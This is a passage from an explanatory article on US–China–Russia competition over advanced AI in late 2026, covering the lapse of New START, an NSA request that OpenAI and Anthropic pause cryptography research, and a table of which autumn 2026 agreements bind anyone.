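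The three countries are far from verified limits of any kind, even on nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and officials on both sides had decades of practice in counting missiles. China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). An AI treaty would have a similar problem, because the country that is behind won't want to freeze its position and the one that is ahead won't want to give up its lead.

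### A request to pause research

The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic in early December to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and military messages secret. Digg summarized the story in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

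The two companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

The request shows that an American agency can see a danger in AI research and ask companies to slow down, even during a race. But it is a special case. The National Security Agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to keep the weaknesses from China, use them itself, or both. If a small team worked with the agency, the United States would have knowledge that its rivals lacked. A government can easily accept this kind of restraint because it doesn't have to fall behind.

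Whether waiting is safe again depends on q, here the chance that somebody else finds the same weaknesses first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, on the grounds that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*). If that is right, q is high, and a pause would mostly delay the people trying to replace the broken codes.

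### What binds anyone

No agreement that governments or companies made in the autumn of 2026 legally requires the United States, China or Russia to hold back an advanced AI. The table shows the status of each step on 5 December.

| Step | Who is bound | What it could change | Evidence of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Anthropic, by its own promise | p, and trust between companies | A commitment, but no known results |
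| A slower pace agreed among companies | Nobody | q between companies | None |
| US–China safety channel | Nobody | q, if officials believe what they hear | None |
| White House accord | Six American companies, voluntarily | p | Deadlines, which had not yet passed |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Nobody, and the accounts differ | p for military use | None |
| Cryptography request | Nobody | p for one kind of research | Companies restricted access to their findings |

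Some binding rules exist, but they have other purposes. American export controls limit what China can buy, not what Washington can release. China's security assessments are mandatory for companies that offer AI to the public, but they don't apply to the army or the ministries.

Most of the steps that have any force deal with p. They may help a government or company learn how dangerous its own system is, which would certainly be useful if the problem were arrogance. They would be much less useful if a government already knew the danger but feared its rival more.

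None of the steps would raise v, the value of coming second. To raise it, the leading country would have to convince the other that losing the race would be tolerable, for example by promising to share medical discoveries or by accepting limits on its own military use of AI. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent did nearly the opposite when he described keeping the lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
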